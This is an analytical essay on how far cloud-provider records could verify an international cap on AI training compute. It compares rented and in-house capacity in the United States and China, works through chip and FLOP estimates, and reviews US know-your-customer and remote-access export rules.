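# The unequal reach of cloud records in verifying limits on AI training across rival states

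## What do cloud records show about AI training, and whose training do they miss?

Under an international limit on AI training, states would promise that nobody in their jurisdiction will train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, or will do so only after reporting it. No such agreement is in force. As in arms control, states would need a way to find out whether a rival had broken its promise. Computing power is attractive to monitor because the most capable models need enormous amounts of it, and AI developers rent much of it from cloud companies, which keep records. Several proposals would use those records as evidence. Their usefulness depends on how much of a country's training runs on rented machines, which differs between the United States and China, the two states that such a limit would most need to bind.

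Training produces a model by repeatedly running text, images or other data through a very large network of numbers, measuring the errors in the output, and adjusting the numbers to reduce those errors. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A frontier training run is among the largest of its day and uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A limit would normally be a number of FLOP, and a run large enough to fall under the agreement is a covered run. A natural candidate for the limit is 10^26 FLOP, the level above which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report their training.

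That number is easier to picture in chips. The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so 40% of peak is a fair working figure. Over 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, one chip therefore performs

10^15 × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP,

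and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 chips. The result moves with the assumptions. At 30% utilisation the developer needs about 43,000 chips and at 50% about 26,000, while a developer willing to wait 180 days can manage with 16,000. Newer chips do the work of several H100s each, so analysts state capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

Most AI developers do not own 32,000 chips, but they can rent time on chips that stay in a provider's building. The provider supplies the power, cooling and network. The customer logs in remotely, installs its own software, and either pays by the chip-hour or reserves a block of machines for months. This is called infrastructure as a service. According to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), a US Commerce Department proposal of January 2024 defined it as a service "offered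 to a consumer" that supplies processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources and lets the consumer run software of its choosing.

### From a rental contract to a finding

A cloud record is the information a provider collects about a customer in the course of business: identity, chips rented, dates, hours used, location and payment. The proposal to use these records for oversight borrows from banking, where the law requires banks to verify who their customers are and keep proof. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, urged the US government to impose the same know-your-customer (KYC) duty on companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing power.

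If a company rented 40,000 H100s in one building for 120 days, the provider would have to collect several records under the requirements that Egan and Heim sketch. These include the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and directors, along with the names, nationalities and identity numbers of its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing power is for, and find out whether the company plans to sublet it.

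Renting 40,000 chips for 120 days comes to about 115 million chip-hours. The customer could have performed at most 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP, if every chip had run at full speed throughout. At 40% utilisation, the figure is 1.7 × 10^26. To stay under 10^26, the customer would have had to use less than 24% of the capacity it was paying for, which is possible but wasteful. Egan and Heim rely on the simplicity of this calculation. Providers bill by the hour, and hours can be converted to FLOP without looking at the customer's data.

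A large total does not prove that a customer carried out one large training run. The same 115 million hours could have gone into twenty separate runs of less than 10^25 FLOP each, or into inference, which is the running of a finished model to answer its users. To tell these apart, the provider needs the invoice and technical data on how the chips are networked, how many work in step, and how the load varies over the day. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers mostly hold such data already and could probably use it to recognise large-scale training and count the computing power it consumed. However, it describes techniques that providers could develop, and it lists resistance to deliberate disguise among the problems still to solve. Training has also become harder to distinguish from inference since the paper was written, because developers now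 put a good deal of computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers in bulk and learns from the scores they receive. On the chips, generating those answers looks much like ordinary service to users.

If the technical data are reliable, an inspector can conclude that a named company very probably carried out a training run above 10^26 FLOP at a known site between two dates. The inspector can check this finding by comparing the contract with the payment and the recorded hours with the site's electricity use.

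### What the finding leaves open

Cloud records do not show an inspector the code, the training data or the model. Heim and colleagues say a provider cannot currently verify details such as what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose can also be hard to verify, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data. Heim and colleagues think customers might one day use the same technology to prove a fact about a workload without revealing the rest, but this needs more research.

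An inspector can do without the training code if the agreement caps only the size of training runs. But if the agreement exempts weather models or bans training for a military purpose, the inspector can use the cloud record only to decide where to start asking questions.

Customers can also avoid reporting by splitting up their activity. American banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by breaking deposits into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that Congress eventually made a crime. Egan and Heim expect the same with computing power, since a developer could cut a project into pieces that each fall below the threshold and spread them over several accounts or providers. One provider can look for a single firm behind many accounts, but detecting a firm that uses several competing providers requires them to share information, which US antitrust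 law may restrict. Regulators also did not enforce the bank reporting rules for the first decade or so, and banks largely ignored them until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

Cloud records can be falsified or misread, but a large part of the world's AI computing power produces none, because no provider rents it to a customer.

### The log of an in-house cluster

An in-house cluster is one that a company owns and uses for its own work. Both founding papers address the difficulty these clusters pose. Egan and Heim wrote that it "could be desirable" for large technology companies to monitor and keep records of their internal use as well, but left the matter for further research. Heim and colleagues went further, choosing the term "compute provider" over "cloud" partly to include firms such as Meta that mostly supply themselves. They also insisted that an AI company should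 not escape the rules by labelling its use internal.

This definition works tolerably well for its main intended use, a government overseeing companies under its own law, with courts and the power to demand documents. If Washington orders Meta to log its training runs, Washington can also check the logs. The definition solves much less between rival states, because the cloud record was valuable only when someone other than the user had written it.

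When a company rents chips from a cloud provider, both organisations record the transaction in their own books, and the payment passes through a bank. The provider loses money if it understates the hours, and the customer loses money if the provider overstates them. A false record needs at least two parties to agree on the falsehood and keep their accounts consistent for years. A company that trains on its own machines has no rental contract or bill. It has a scheduler log, a file listing which jobs ran on which chips and when, but the company writes and stores that file and can rewrite it.

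A cluster owner's scheduler log may be accurate, but a rival state has only the owner's word for it. That makes the log a declaration, meaning an owner's own statement of what clusters it has and what it uses them for. Whoever receives a declaration has to ask whether it is true (correctness) and whether it leaves anything out (completeness). A cloud company's accounts help answer both questions, at least for the machines it rents out. A scheduler log from one building does not help detect a second building that the owner never mentioned.

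Some cloud providers are only partly separate from the AI developers they serve. Heim and colleagues pointed in 2024 to the close ties between OpenAI and Microsoft, and between Anthropic and both Amazon and Google. A provider with a stake in its customer's success has a motive to protect that customer, but it keeps its own books and answers to its own auditors, so it seems right to count its records as separate and trust them somewhat less. When a company puts its own chips in a rented building, the landlord can document floor space and electricity but not how many chip-hours each job used, so the cluster should be counted as in-house.

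### Coverage share

The size of the gap for a given state can be measured by its coverage share, the fraction of its large-scale AI computing power whose use appears in the records of a provider separate from the user. The total includes all such computing power that the state's companies, agencies and armed forces use, wherever the chips are. Counting by territory would miss the substantial capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

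The ratio needs two versions, because "separate from the user" can mean separate from the company or separate from the state behind it.

- Broad coverage share = capacity whose use appears in the records of any separate provider ÷ all capacity that the state's organisations use.
- Strict coverage share = capacity whose use appears in the records of a separate provider outside the state's control ÷ all capacity that the state's organisations use.

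Suppose a state's organisations use a million H100-equivalents. They own 300,000 and run them in-house, rent 500,000 from the state's own cloud companies, and rent 200,000 from foreign ones. The broad share, which counts everything they rent, is 70%. The strict share, which counts only what they rent from foreign companies, is 20%.

A domestic regulator cares about the broad figure, but a rival state cares mostly about the strict one, because a government that meant to cheat could order a cloud company under its jurisdiction to alter or withhold its records. Beijing therefore has little reason to trust Amazon's records of an American laboratory, and the same is true of Washington and Alibaba's records of a Chinese one. Domestic records still have some value, because a lie that involves two companies and a ministry is known to more people who could reveal it. Control also depends on ownership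 as well as location, so a data centre in Malaysia that belongs to a Chinese parent and rents to a Chinese developer should fail the strict test.

Neither ratio is the probability of catching a violation. In the hypothetical state above, the 300,000 in-house chips could handle nine covered runs at once, and a government that wanted to hide a run would naturally use them. The coverage share can therefore be 70% while the detection rate for hidden runs is near zero.

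### Whether the law requires these records

Cloud companies keep billing data to get paid. As of late 2026, the United States has patchy legal requirements for them to verify customers' identities, keep records of those checks and report large training runs.

The most direct attempt to track AI training through cloud providers is the Commerce Department proposal of 29 January 2024. It rests in part on Executive Order 13984 and would require American infrastructure providers to verify the identity of foreign persons who open or hold accounts (Justia, 2024). Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* adds that providers would have to keep records and tell the government when foreign persons use American services to train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The proposal covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted the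 government to extend it to domestic customers at frontier scale, but that never happened. The proposal appears not to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry whose summary is based on a March 2025 copy of the document, lists it as proposed and not yet enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on which the training reports depended.

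Congress has tried a different route with the Remote Access Security Act. US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs those controls, long held that renting out computing power was not an export. The House passed a first version of the bill in 2024. It reached the Senate on 10 September, according to U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2024), but went no further. The House passed the bill again on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and the Senate sent it to the Banking Committee the next day. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), it would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips as it regulates their export, with licences and penalties. The bill was still waiting in the Senate in mid-November, according to Mint's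 *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*, which relayed a CNBC report, and it had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It will lapse, as the 2024 version did, unless the Senate passes it before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

Passing the Act would not by itself create the records a treaty inspector wants, because it gives BIS a power but leaves BIS to write the rules for customer checks. The Act is also narrow. The bill's definition of remote access, as quoted by Baker McKenzie, covers access "by a foreign person" only where the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

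BIS has meanwhile gone ahead without the Act, and its interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it gives significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip power. The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 H100s. A customer with 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so any covered run by a Chinese company on a foreign cloud would use many times the threshold amount of computing power.

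This rule does produce some records. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep evidence of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese or other listed companies directly or indirectly own or control its customers. If a data centre will not supply the information, the exporter must resolve that red flag before shipping. But these are ownership records collected to enforce an export control, and the rule does not require anyone to report the size of a training run. WilmerHale also doubts whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule, partly because the bureau had argued for the Remote Access Security Act as though it needed the Act to gain that authority.

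None of these measures, in force or pending, covers American laboratories that rent from American cloud companies or in-house clusters in either country. The new rule may even reduce the evidence available about China. Chips that Chinese firms rent from foreign providers are the only part of China's computing power that counts towards the country's strict coverage share. Data centres that already sell these firms more than the threshold amount have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face export restrictions. If BIS refuses most of those licences, some of the work will probably move to clusters inside China, where Beijing controls the only records.

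## How much frontier training in the United States and China would cloud records cover?

The leading American developers rent roughly half of the computing power they use, so the records of commercial clouds, which an inspector could read, may cover only part of their training. Such records could also cover some Chinese training, because Chinese companies have trained some of their best models on chips that they rent in Southeast Asia.

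### Who rents and who owns in the United States

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI chips, data centres and models. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five American developers were using in December 2025. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the calculations and identifies which developers rent.

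| Developer | Capacity used, H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Nearly all rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Nearly all rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly Meta's own, about 91,000 rented |
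| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly SpaceX's own, about 61,000 rented or at smaller sites |

The five medians add up to about 6.13 million, of which OpenAI and Anthropic account for 2.93 million, or 48%. Adding the small rented parts at Meta and SpaceXAI brings the share to about 50%. The documentation lists SpaceXAI at 635,000 rather than 615,000, but this does not change the result.

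The intervals make more difference. If OpenAI and Anthropic were at the bottom of their intervals and the other three developers at the top of theirs, the rented share would be 30%, and the reverse would make it 64%. All five errors would rarely fall in either of these patterns. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a range of about 40% to 57%.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity in two ways, a check it could not make for Google. OpenAI has disclosed that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to 1.74 million H100-equivalents using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. Its second estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year and the going price of a chip-hour, was 1.64 million. Anthropic's figures are less consistent. Its reported cloud bill was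 42% of OpenAI's, but a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors put Anthropic's electrical capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or a surge in capacity late in the year might explain the difference.

For Google, Epoch AI had to work from the chips the company owns. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google has almost 4 million H100-equivalents in its own TPU chips and more than a million in Nvidia chips. Epoch AI deducted chips that were probably still awaiting installation, then estimated how much of the rest went to DeepMind, the division that builds the Gemini models. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, but that half includes Gemini running for business customers. Epoch AI estimated DeepMind's share at 46%, with an interval from 32% to 67%. Meta uses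 many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements, and its AI laboratory's share could be anything from 33% to 81%. Epoch AI acknowledges that both splits involve a good deal of guesswork, and a foreign government working from the same disclosures would also have to guess.

These figures combine research, training and inference, but a limit on training would apply to only part of that computing. OpenAI split its 2025 capacity roughly evenly between serving users and research and development, and in 2024 most of its research capacity went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training. Epoch AI's evidence weakly suggests that DeepMind used roughly a million H100-equivalents for research and development. Epoch AI gives no such breakdown for Meta or SpaceXAI, so the rented share of training alone is unknown. That share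 would also be near half if the five companies divided their machines among these uses in similar proportions.

Google, Meta and SpaceX own about 3 million of the H100-equivalents in the table. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days takes 32,000 chips, so the three companies could do about 95 covered runs at once if the machines did nothing else. Meta has already trained at this scale. It used 32,000 H100s for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, and never released the model. Meta had barely begun to rent chips at the time, so what outsiders know about that run comes from Meta. xAI moved from renting chips to owning them in 2024. It trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, and that September it opened the first part of Colossus, its own site near Memphis, with 100,000 chips.

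In-house capacity can also become rented capacity. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of the first Colossus data centre and part of the second for $1.25 billion a month. The first holds over 220,000 chips, or roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents. On the December figures, that contract shifts about 4.5% of the five companies' capacity from in-house to rented, though the chips stay in place. SpaceX has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month.

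Anthropic rents computing power from Google and SpaceX, both of which sell rival models. A competitor has little reason to hide a customer's violation, so its records are somewhat more believable than an investor's, though it might be tempted to exaggerate one. Google is both a competitor of Anthropic and an investor in it.

The rented share could rise or fall. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple the previous year, and Meta has signed cloud contracts worth perhaps $7 billion to $8 billion a year with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want their own machines, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. The rented share would fall if they owned and ran the machines themselves.

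The five developers used less than a third of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Most of the world's AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, a term for Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle. These companies rent out chips, supply them to their own laboratories, and use them to run products such as advertising systems, and Epoch AI cannot tell which use is the largest. The 48% therefore applies to the companies most likely to carry out a covered run, and nobody has a comparable figure for all American computing power.

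That 48% is a broad coverage share. The strict share, which leaves out providers under the state's own control, is close to zero for the United States because Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX are all American. The main exception among the contracts above is Nebius, a Dutch company with a five-year, $3 billion deal with Meta. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, that buys about 50,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of what the five developers use, and the capacity was probably not running at the end of 2025.

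### China's 2.8 million chips

Estimates for China are much rougher. The most detailed count comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up chips by the route through which Chinese organisations obtained them and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Its components are:

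- about 460,000 that Chinese buyers imported legally, nearly all from Nvidia (395,000 to 570,000);
- about 452,000 that smugglers brought in (193,500 to 1,345,000);
- about 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers, of which Huawei supplied some 700,000 (560,000 to 1,100,000);
- about 1,026,000 that Chinese companies use remotely in data centres abroad (600,000 to 1,800,000).

The total of 2.8 million already includes rented chips, so adding a separate estimate of rentals would count them twice. The stock inside China is about 1.8 million.

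The demand-side instalment of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* checks the total by estimating how many chips China would need for the work it visibly does, from chatbots to video surveillance. The minimum is about 558,000. The article then assumes that only 20% of all China's chips are busy at any moment, because many are in transit, in reserve or idle between jobs, which again gives a total of 2.8 million. The two authors did not compare numbers until they had finished. But the total depends heavily on the 20% assumption. It would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%, so the match is weaker support than it looks.

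A reader commenting on the first article cites a figure from a Chinese government speech for the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025, 1.59 million petaFLOPS (1 petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second). If officials used the same precision as the usual H100 rating of 10^15 operations a second, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from ChinaTalk's 1.8 million inside China. This national total does not show who runs the machines.

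Only a small part of this stock would be used for training that a limit covers. The demand-side article estimates that all Chinese training uses about 298 million H100-hours a year, the work of a dedicated pool of some 128,000 chips. At 40% of peak speed, that yields about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, or four runs at a threshold of 10^26. The estimate is based on DeepSeek's V3 model, for which the company disclosed 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. That run comes to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the threshold. The article raises the disclosed figure by half to allow for under-reporting, but a model from 2024 is a dated guide to what Chinese laboratories were training in 2026, and the true number of large runs is probably higher.

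### Training in Southeast Asia

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent abroad the Nvidia chips they were barred from buying. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, increasingly trained their most important models, Qwen and Doubao, in data centres leased from non-Chinese operators based in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, which relays a Financial Times investigation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries.

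People in the Chinese industry call this "train abroad, run at home". Data-centre staff told Caijing, for an August 2026 article on the growing risks of using Southeast Asian computing power (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*), that developers do the demanding training overseas and keep inference, which can run on weaker chips, inside China. The article also reports the most prominent allegation, made on 22 July 2026 by Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. He said that Moonshot AI had used a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand to train its models. Beijing's public reply the next day did not address the cluster, so the claim rests on his word.

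It seems safe to treat a good part of the foreign capacity as usable for training, since several independent reports describe Chinese models trained in the region. If the foreign chips only did inference, foreign cloud records would be nearly irrelevant to a training limit. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending signals between China and distant data centres. That objection looks mistaken for a run inside a single site, because the chips that must constantly exchange data are in the same building and an engineer in Beijing only has to log in. Delay would be a serious obstacle to spreading one run over several countries, so a total made up of many small rentals overstates the capacity available for a covered run. A reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger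 barrier than delay.

How much American compute Chinese companies rent through the cloud is uncertain. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) uses journalists' reports and company disclosures to estimate about 670,000 H100-equivalents, which she treats as both a lower bound and the most likely figure. Her upper bound of 9 million is all the capacity she thinks was available for commercial rent worldwide after American laboratories had taken their share, so it is a ceiling on what Chinese companies could have rented, not an estimate of what they did rent. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1,026,000 comes from a simulation that assigns a range to each reported project, then scales up the total to account for unreported deals. The largest uncertainty among these projects is a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in the Malaysian state of Johor. Both estimates predate the new American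 rule.

Foreign cloud records of these contracts would be quite informative. A B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so Tencent's 15,000 equal about 37,500 H100s and could together finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 77 days. Tencent also has a deal with Oracle for 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. If those chips are of the same generation, they could handle seven covered runs at once, and Oracle's records would show it.

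Dividing ChinaTalk's rentals by its total gives a strict coverage share of 36% for China. With King's 670,000 in place of ChinaTalk's figure, the share is 27%. Varying only the rentals across ChinaTalk's interval gives a range of 25% to 50%. These are all upper bounds, because Chinese parent companies own some of the foreign capacity. ChinaTalk counted clusters that Chinese companies had built abroad along with those they rented, and Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. If Chinese owners held a quarter of the overseas total, the 36% share would fall to 27%.

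The cloud records that matter to a rival are those the other government does not control. Such records cover perhaps a quarter or a third of the AI computing power that Chinese organisations use but almost none of what American developers use, so they miss a larger share of American training.

A cloud provider may hold records that no one outside the company has read. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves firms with headquarters in China, and none would say. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent chips overseas. A treaty inspector would also need the consent of Malaysia, Japan or whichever state hosts the machines. Malaysia may start collecting its own records, since its trade minister has said that data centres there will have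 to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard.

The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese customers most likely prefer data centres in third countries to those on American soil because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. A company planning a forbidden training run would therefore be the least likely to place it with a foreign provider, even if it has used one for ordinary work.

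### The American squeeze on foreign rentals

China's strict coverage share was probably at its highest in the middle of 2026. Nvidia had already told its cloud partners orally that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, and the US licensing rule of 19 November followed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cites three people who said that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad the week before the rule took effect. Their immediate worry was that a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive might provoke tighter controls.

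Sellers have since gone further than the rule requires. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* relays reports that chip dealers are refusing to supply any cloud company that serves Chinese clients, and that Nvidia has held up server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Rents for one of Nvidia's best chips had fallen by about 7% in a month as Asian providers looked for American customers instead. A Chinese company also cannot avoid the rule by hiring someone else to do the training. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule applies when a foreign data centre trains or supplies models for Chinese entities.

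If half of the rented capacity moved to China and China's total stayed the same, the strict share would fall from 36% to 18%. Some foreign rentals should continue, because the rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, which pick videos or products for customers. National Law Review notes that a company must file with BIS to rely on this exemption. The filings would create a useful list of large Chinese rentals, though a renter hiding a training run would have good reason to describe it as recommendation work.

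### Inside China

The broad share depends most on the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. Public estimates group these chips by where they came from, not by who runs them. There are four kinds of holding, and one overlaps with the other three.

Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance all run commercial clouds inside China. MiniMax and Moonshot, two independent developers, both lease computing capacity at home as well as abroad, according to Tom's Hardware. Their Chinese providers hold records much like those Microsoft holds on OpenAI. But the largest Chinese cloud companies also develop leading models. When Alibaba trains Qwen on Alibaba Cloud, the record is in-house, as Google's is when DeepMind trains Gemini. Requiring Chinese clouds to hand over customer records would expose their tenants but leave out much of their own work, unless the requirement also covered internal use. There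 is no public estimate of how many chips these companies rent out.

DeepSeek is the usual example of a Chinese developer that trains on its own cluster. It published its figures for V3 voluntarily, and a ChinaTalk author raised them by half because he thinks Chinese laboratories have strong incentives to understate their computing power. Low figures make the companies look efficient and make export controls look either successful or pointless, depending on the reader. There is no reliable total for in-house clusters either.

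State-owned telecom companies, such as China Mobile, and provincial and city governments have also built AI computing centres. Many of these rent or allot time to local firms and universities, so an operator separate from the user keeps records, and they count towards the broad share. They fail the strict test more plainly than Alibaba's centres do, because the state owns the record-keeper outright. Their combined size is also unknown. The government's national total presumably includes private machines, so it is not a measure of their size.

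Smuggled chips overlap with the other categories, since they may end up in private clusters, commercial clouds or public computing centres. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Prosecutors and journalists have publicly alleged the diversion of nearly 300,000. The rest of the estimate depends on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI assumes is between 10% and 80%. Its median is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were recent models. Using Epoch AI's median would raise the estimated stock inside China to about 2 million and lower the strict share by two or three points.

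Smuggling matters more for coverage than these few points suggest, because the smuggled stock includes many of the best training chips in China. The H20, which makes up nearly half of China's legal imports by computing power, is mainly useful for inference, and ChinaTalk doubts that Huawei's chips perform as well as specified. A data centre with 10,000 smuggled B200s would also be unlikely to keep honest records of them for a foreign inspector, even if it rented them out in the ordinary way.

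### If Chinese clouds had to hand over records

Since nobody knows how much of the capacity inside China is rented, the broad coverage share can only be calculated for assumed values. Chips inside China make up about 64% of ChinaTalk's total and foreign rentals the other 36%. If a fraction *s* of the domestic capacity is rented from a separate Chinese provider, then

broad coverage share ≈ 36% + 64% × *s*.

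If Chinese providers rent out none of the domestic capacity, the broad share equals the strict one. It rises to 52% if they rent out a quarter, slightly above the 48% for the five leading American developers, and to 68% if they rent out half. So an agreement that required domestic clouds to disclose their records could well cover as large a share of China's computing power as of America's, and possibly a larger one. The gain would come entirely from records that Beijing controls, and almost all of the American 48% likewise comes from records that Washington controls.

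The American and Chinese percentages cover different things, and no published data can correct for this. The American one describes five developers, while the Chinese one describes every AI chip available to Chinese organisations, including those that rank videos and analyse surveillance footage. A Chinese figure for frontier developers alone would probably show a higher foreign share, at least before November 2026, because the big developers sent training abroad and kept other work at home. Domestic production lowers the foreign share. Huawei expected to make 1.6 million AI chips in 2026, more than the 1.25 million that ChinaTalk counts from Huawei's two main models since 2024.

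### Public machines in Europe and American campuses in the Gulf

Governments own only a small part of the world's large AI machines. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025) examined some 500 systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that companies' share of the computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, though their sample covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of world capacity. Public ownership is most visible in Europe. JUPITER, which opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100, and the whole machine would need about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP. It belongs to EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating states, and a research centre at Jülich runs it and allots time to outside users. Someone other than the user therefore holds the allocation records, and one government would find it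 hard to falsify them without its partners noticing.

In the Gulf, local companies often own the site and American ones use it. When OpenAI announced its Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the plan was for the Emirati company G42 to build it and for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it. G42 would know about the building and its electricity use, but the American firms would hold the record of chip-hours. Gulf campuses could raise the American strict share only where a local company runs the chips and rents them to an American developer. In November 2025, the Saudi state-owned company Humain announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI. Whichever company operates the chips there would hold the usage records.

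### Both countries under both measures

The table compares these estimates. "Unknown" means that no public estimate exists, and the broad shares for China are hypothetical, based on an assumption about domestic renting.

| | Capacity counted (H100-equivalents) | Broad coverage share | Strict coverage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, five leading developers, December 2025 | 6.1 million | About 48–50%, plausibly 40–57% | Under 1% |
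| United States, all AI computing power | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, probably close to zero |
| China, all AI computing power, before the November 2026 rule | About 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | Unknown. 52% if a quarter of domestic capacity is rented, 68% if half is | At most 27% with King's rental figure or 36% with ChinaTalk's |
| China, all AI computing power, after the rule | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, probably lower |
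| Training runs above 10^26 FLOP only, either country | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

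## What would happen to military and intelligence clusters?

Armies and intelligence agencies use some of the chips in both countries' totals, but no public figure separates these chips from the rest. They are the hardest part of the gap to close because the government that signed the agreement would have to open its own logs, and it has reasons other than cheating to show a rival as little as possible. Military machines would also be the most convenient place for a government to cheat.

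### Computing for the American armed forces and intelligence agencies

The US government rents much of its classified computing from the same companies that serve the public. Amazon opened the first commercial cloud for classified work in 2014, in data centres with no connection to outside networks, and added a secret-level one in 2017. The armed forces buy cloud services through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability programme. According to DefenseScoop, Google, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft have competed for its orders since December 2022 and had won more than $3 billion of a possible $9 billion by the time the Pentagon was planning a successor. One Department of Defense contract under the programme has separate order lines for unclassified and secret services. *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders* (DVIDS, June 2026) describes the programme as covering every classification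 level.

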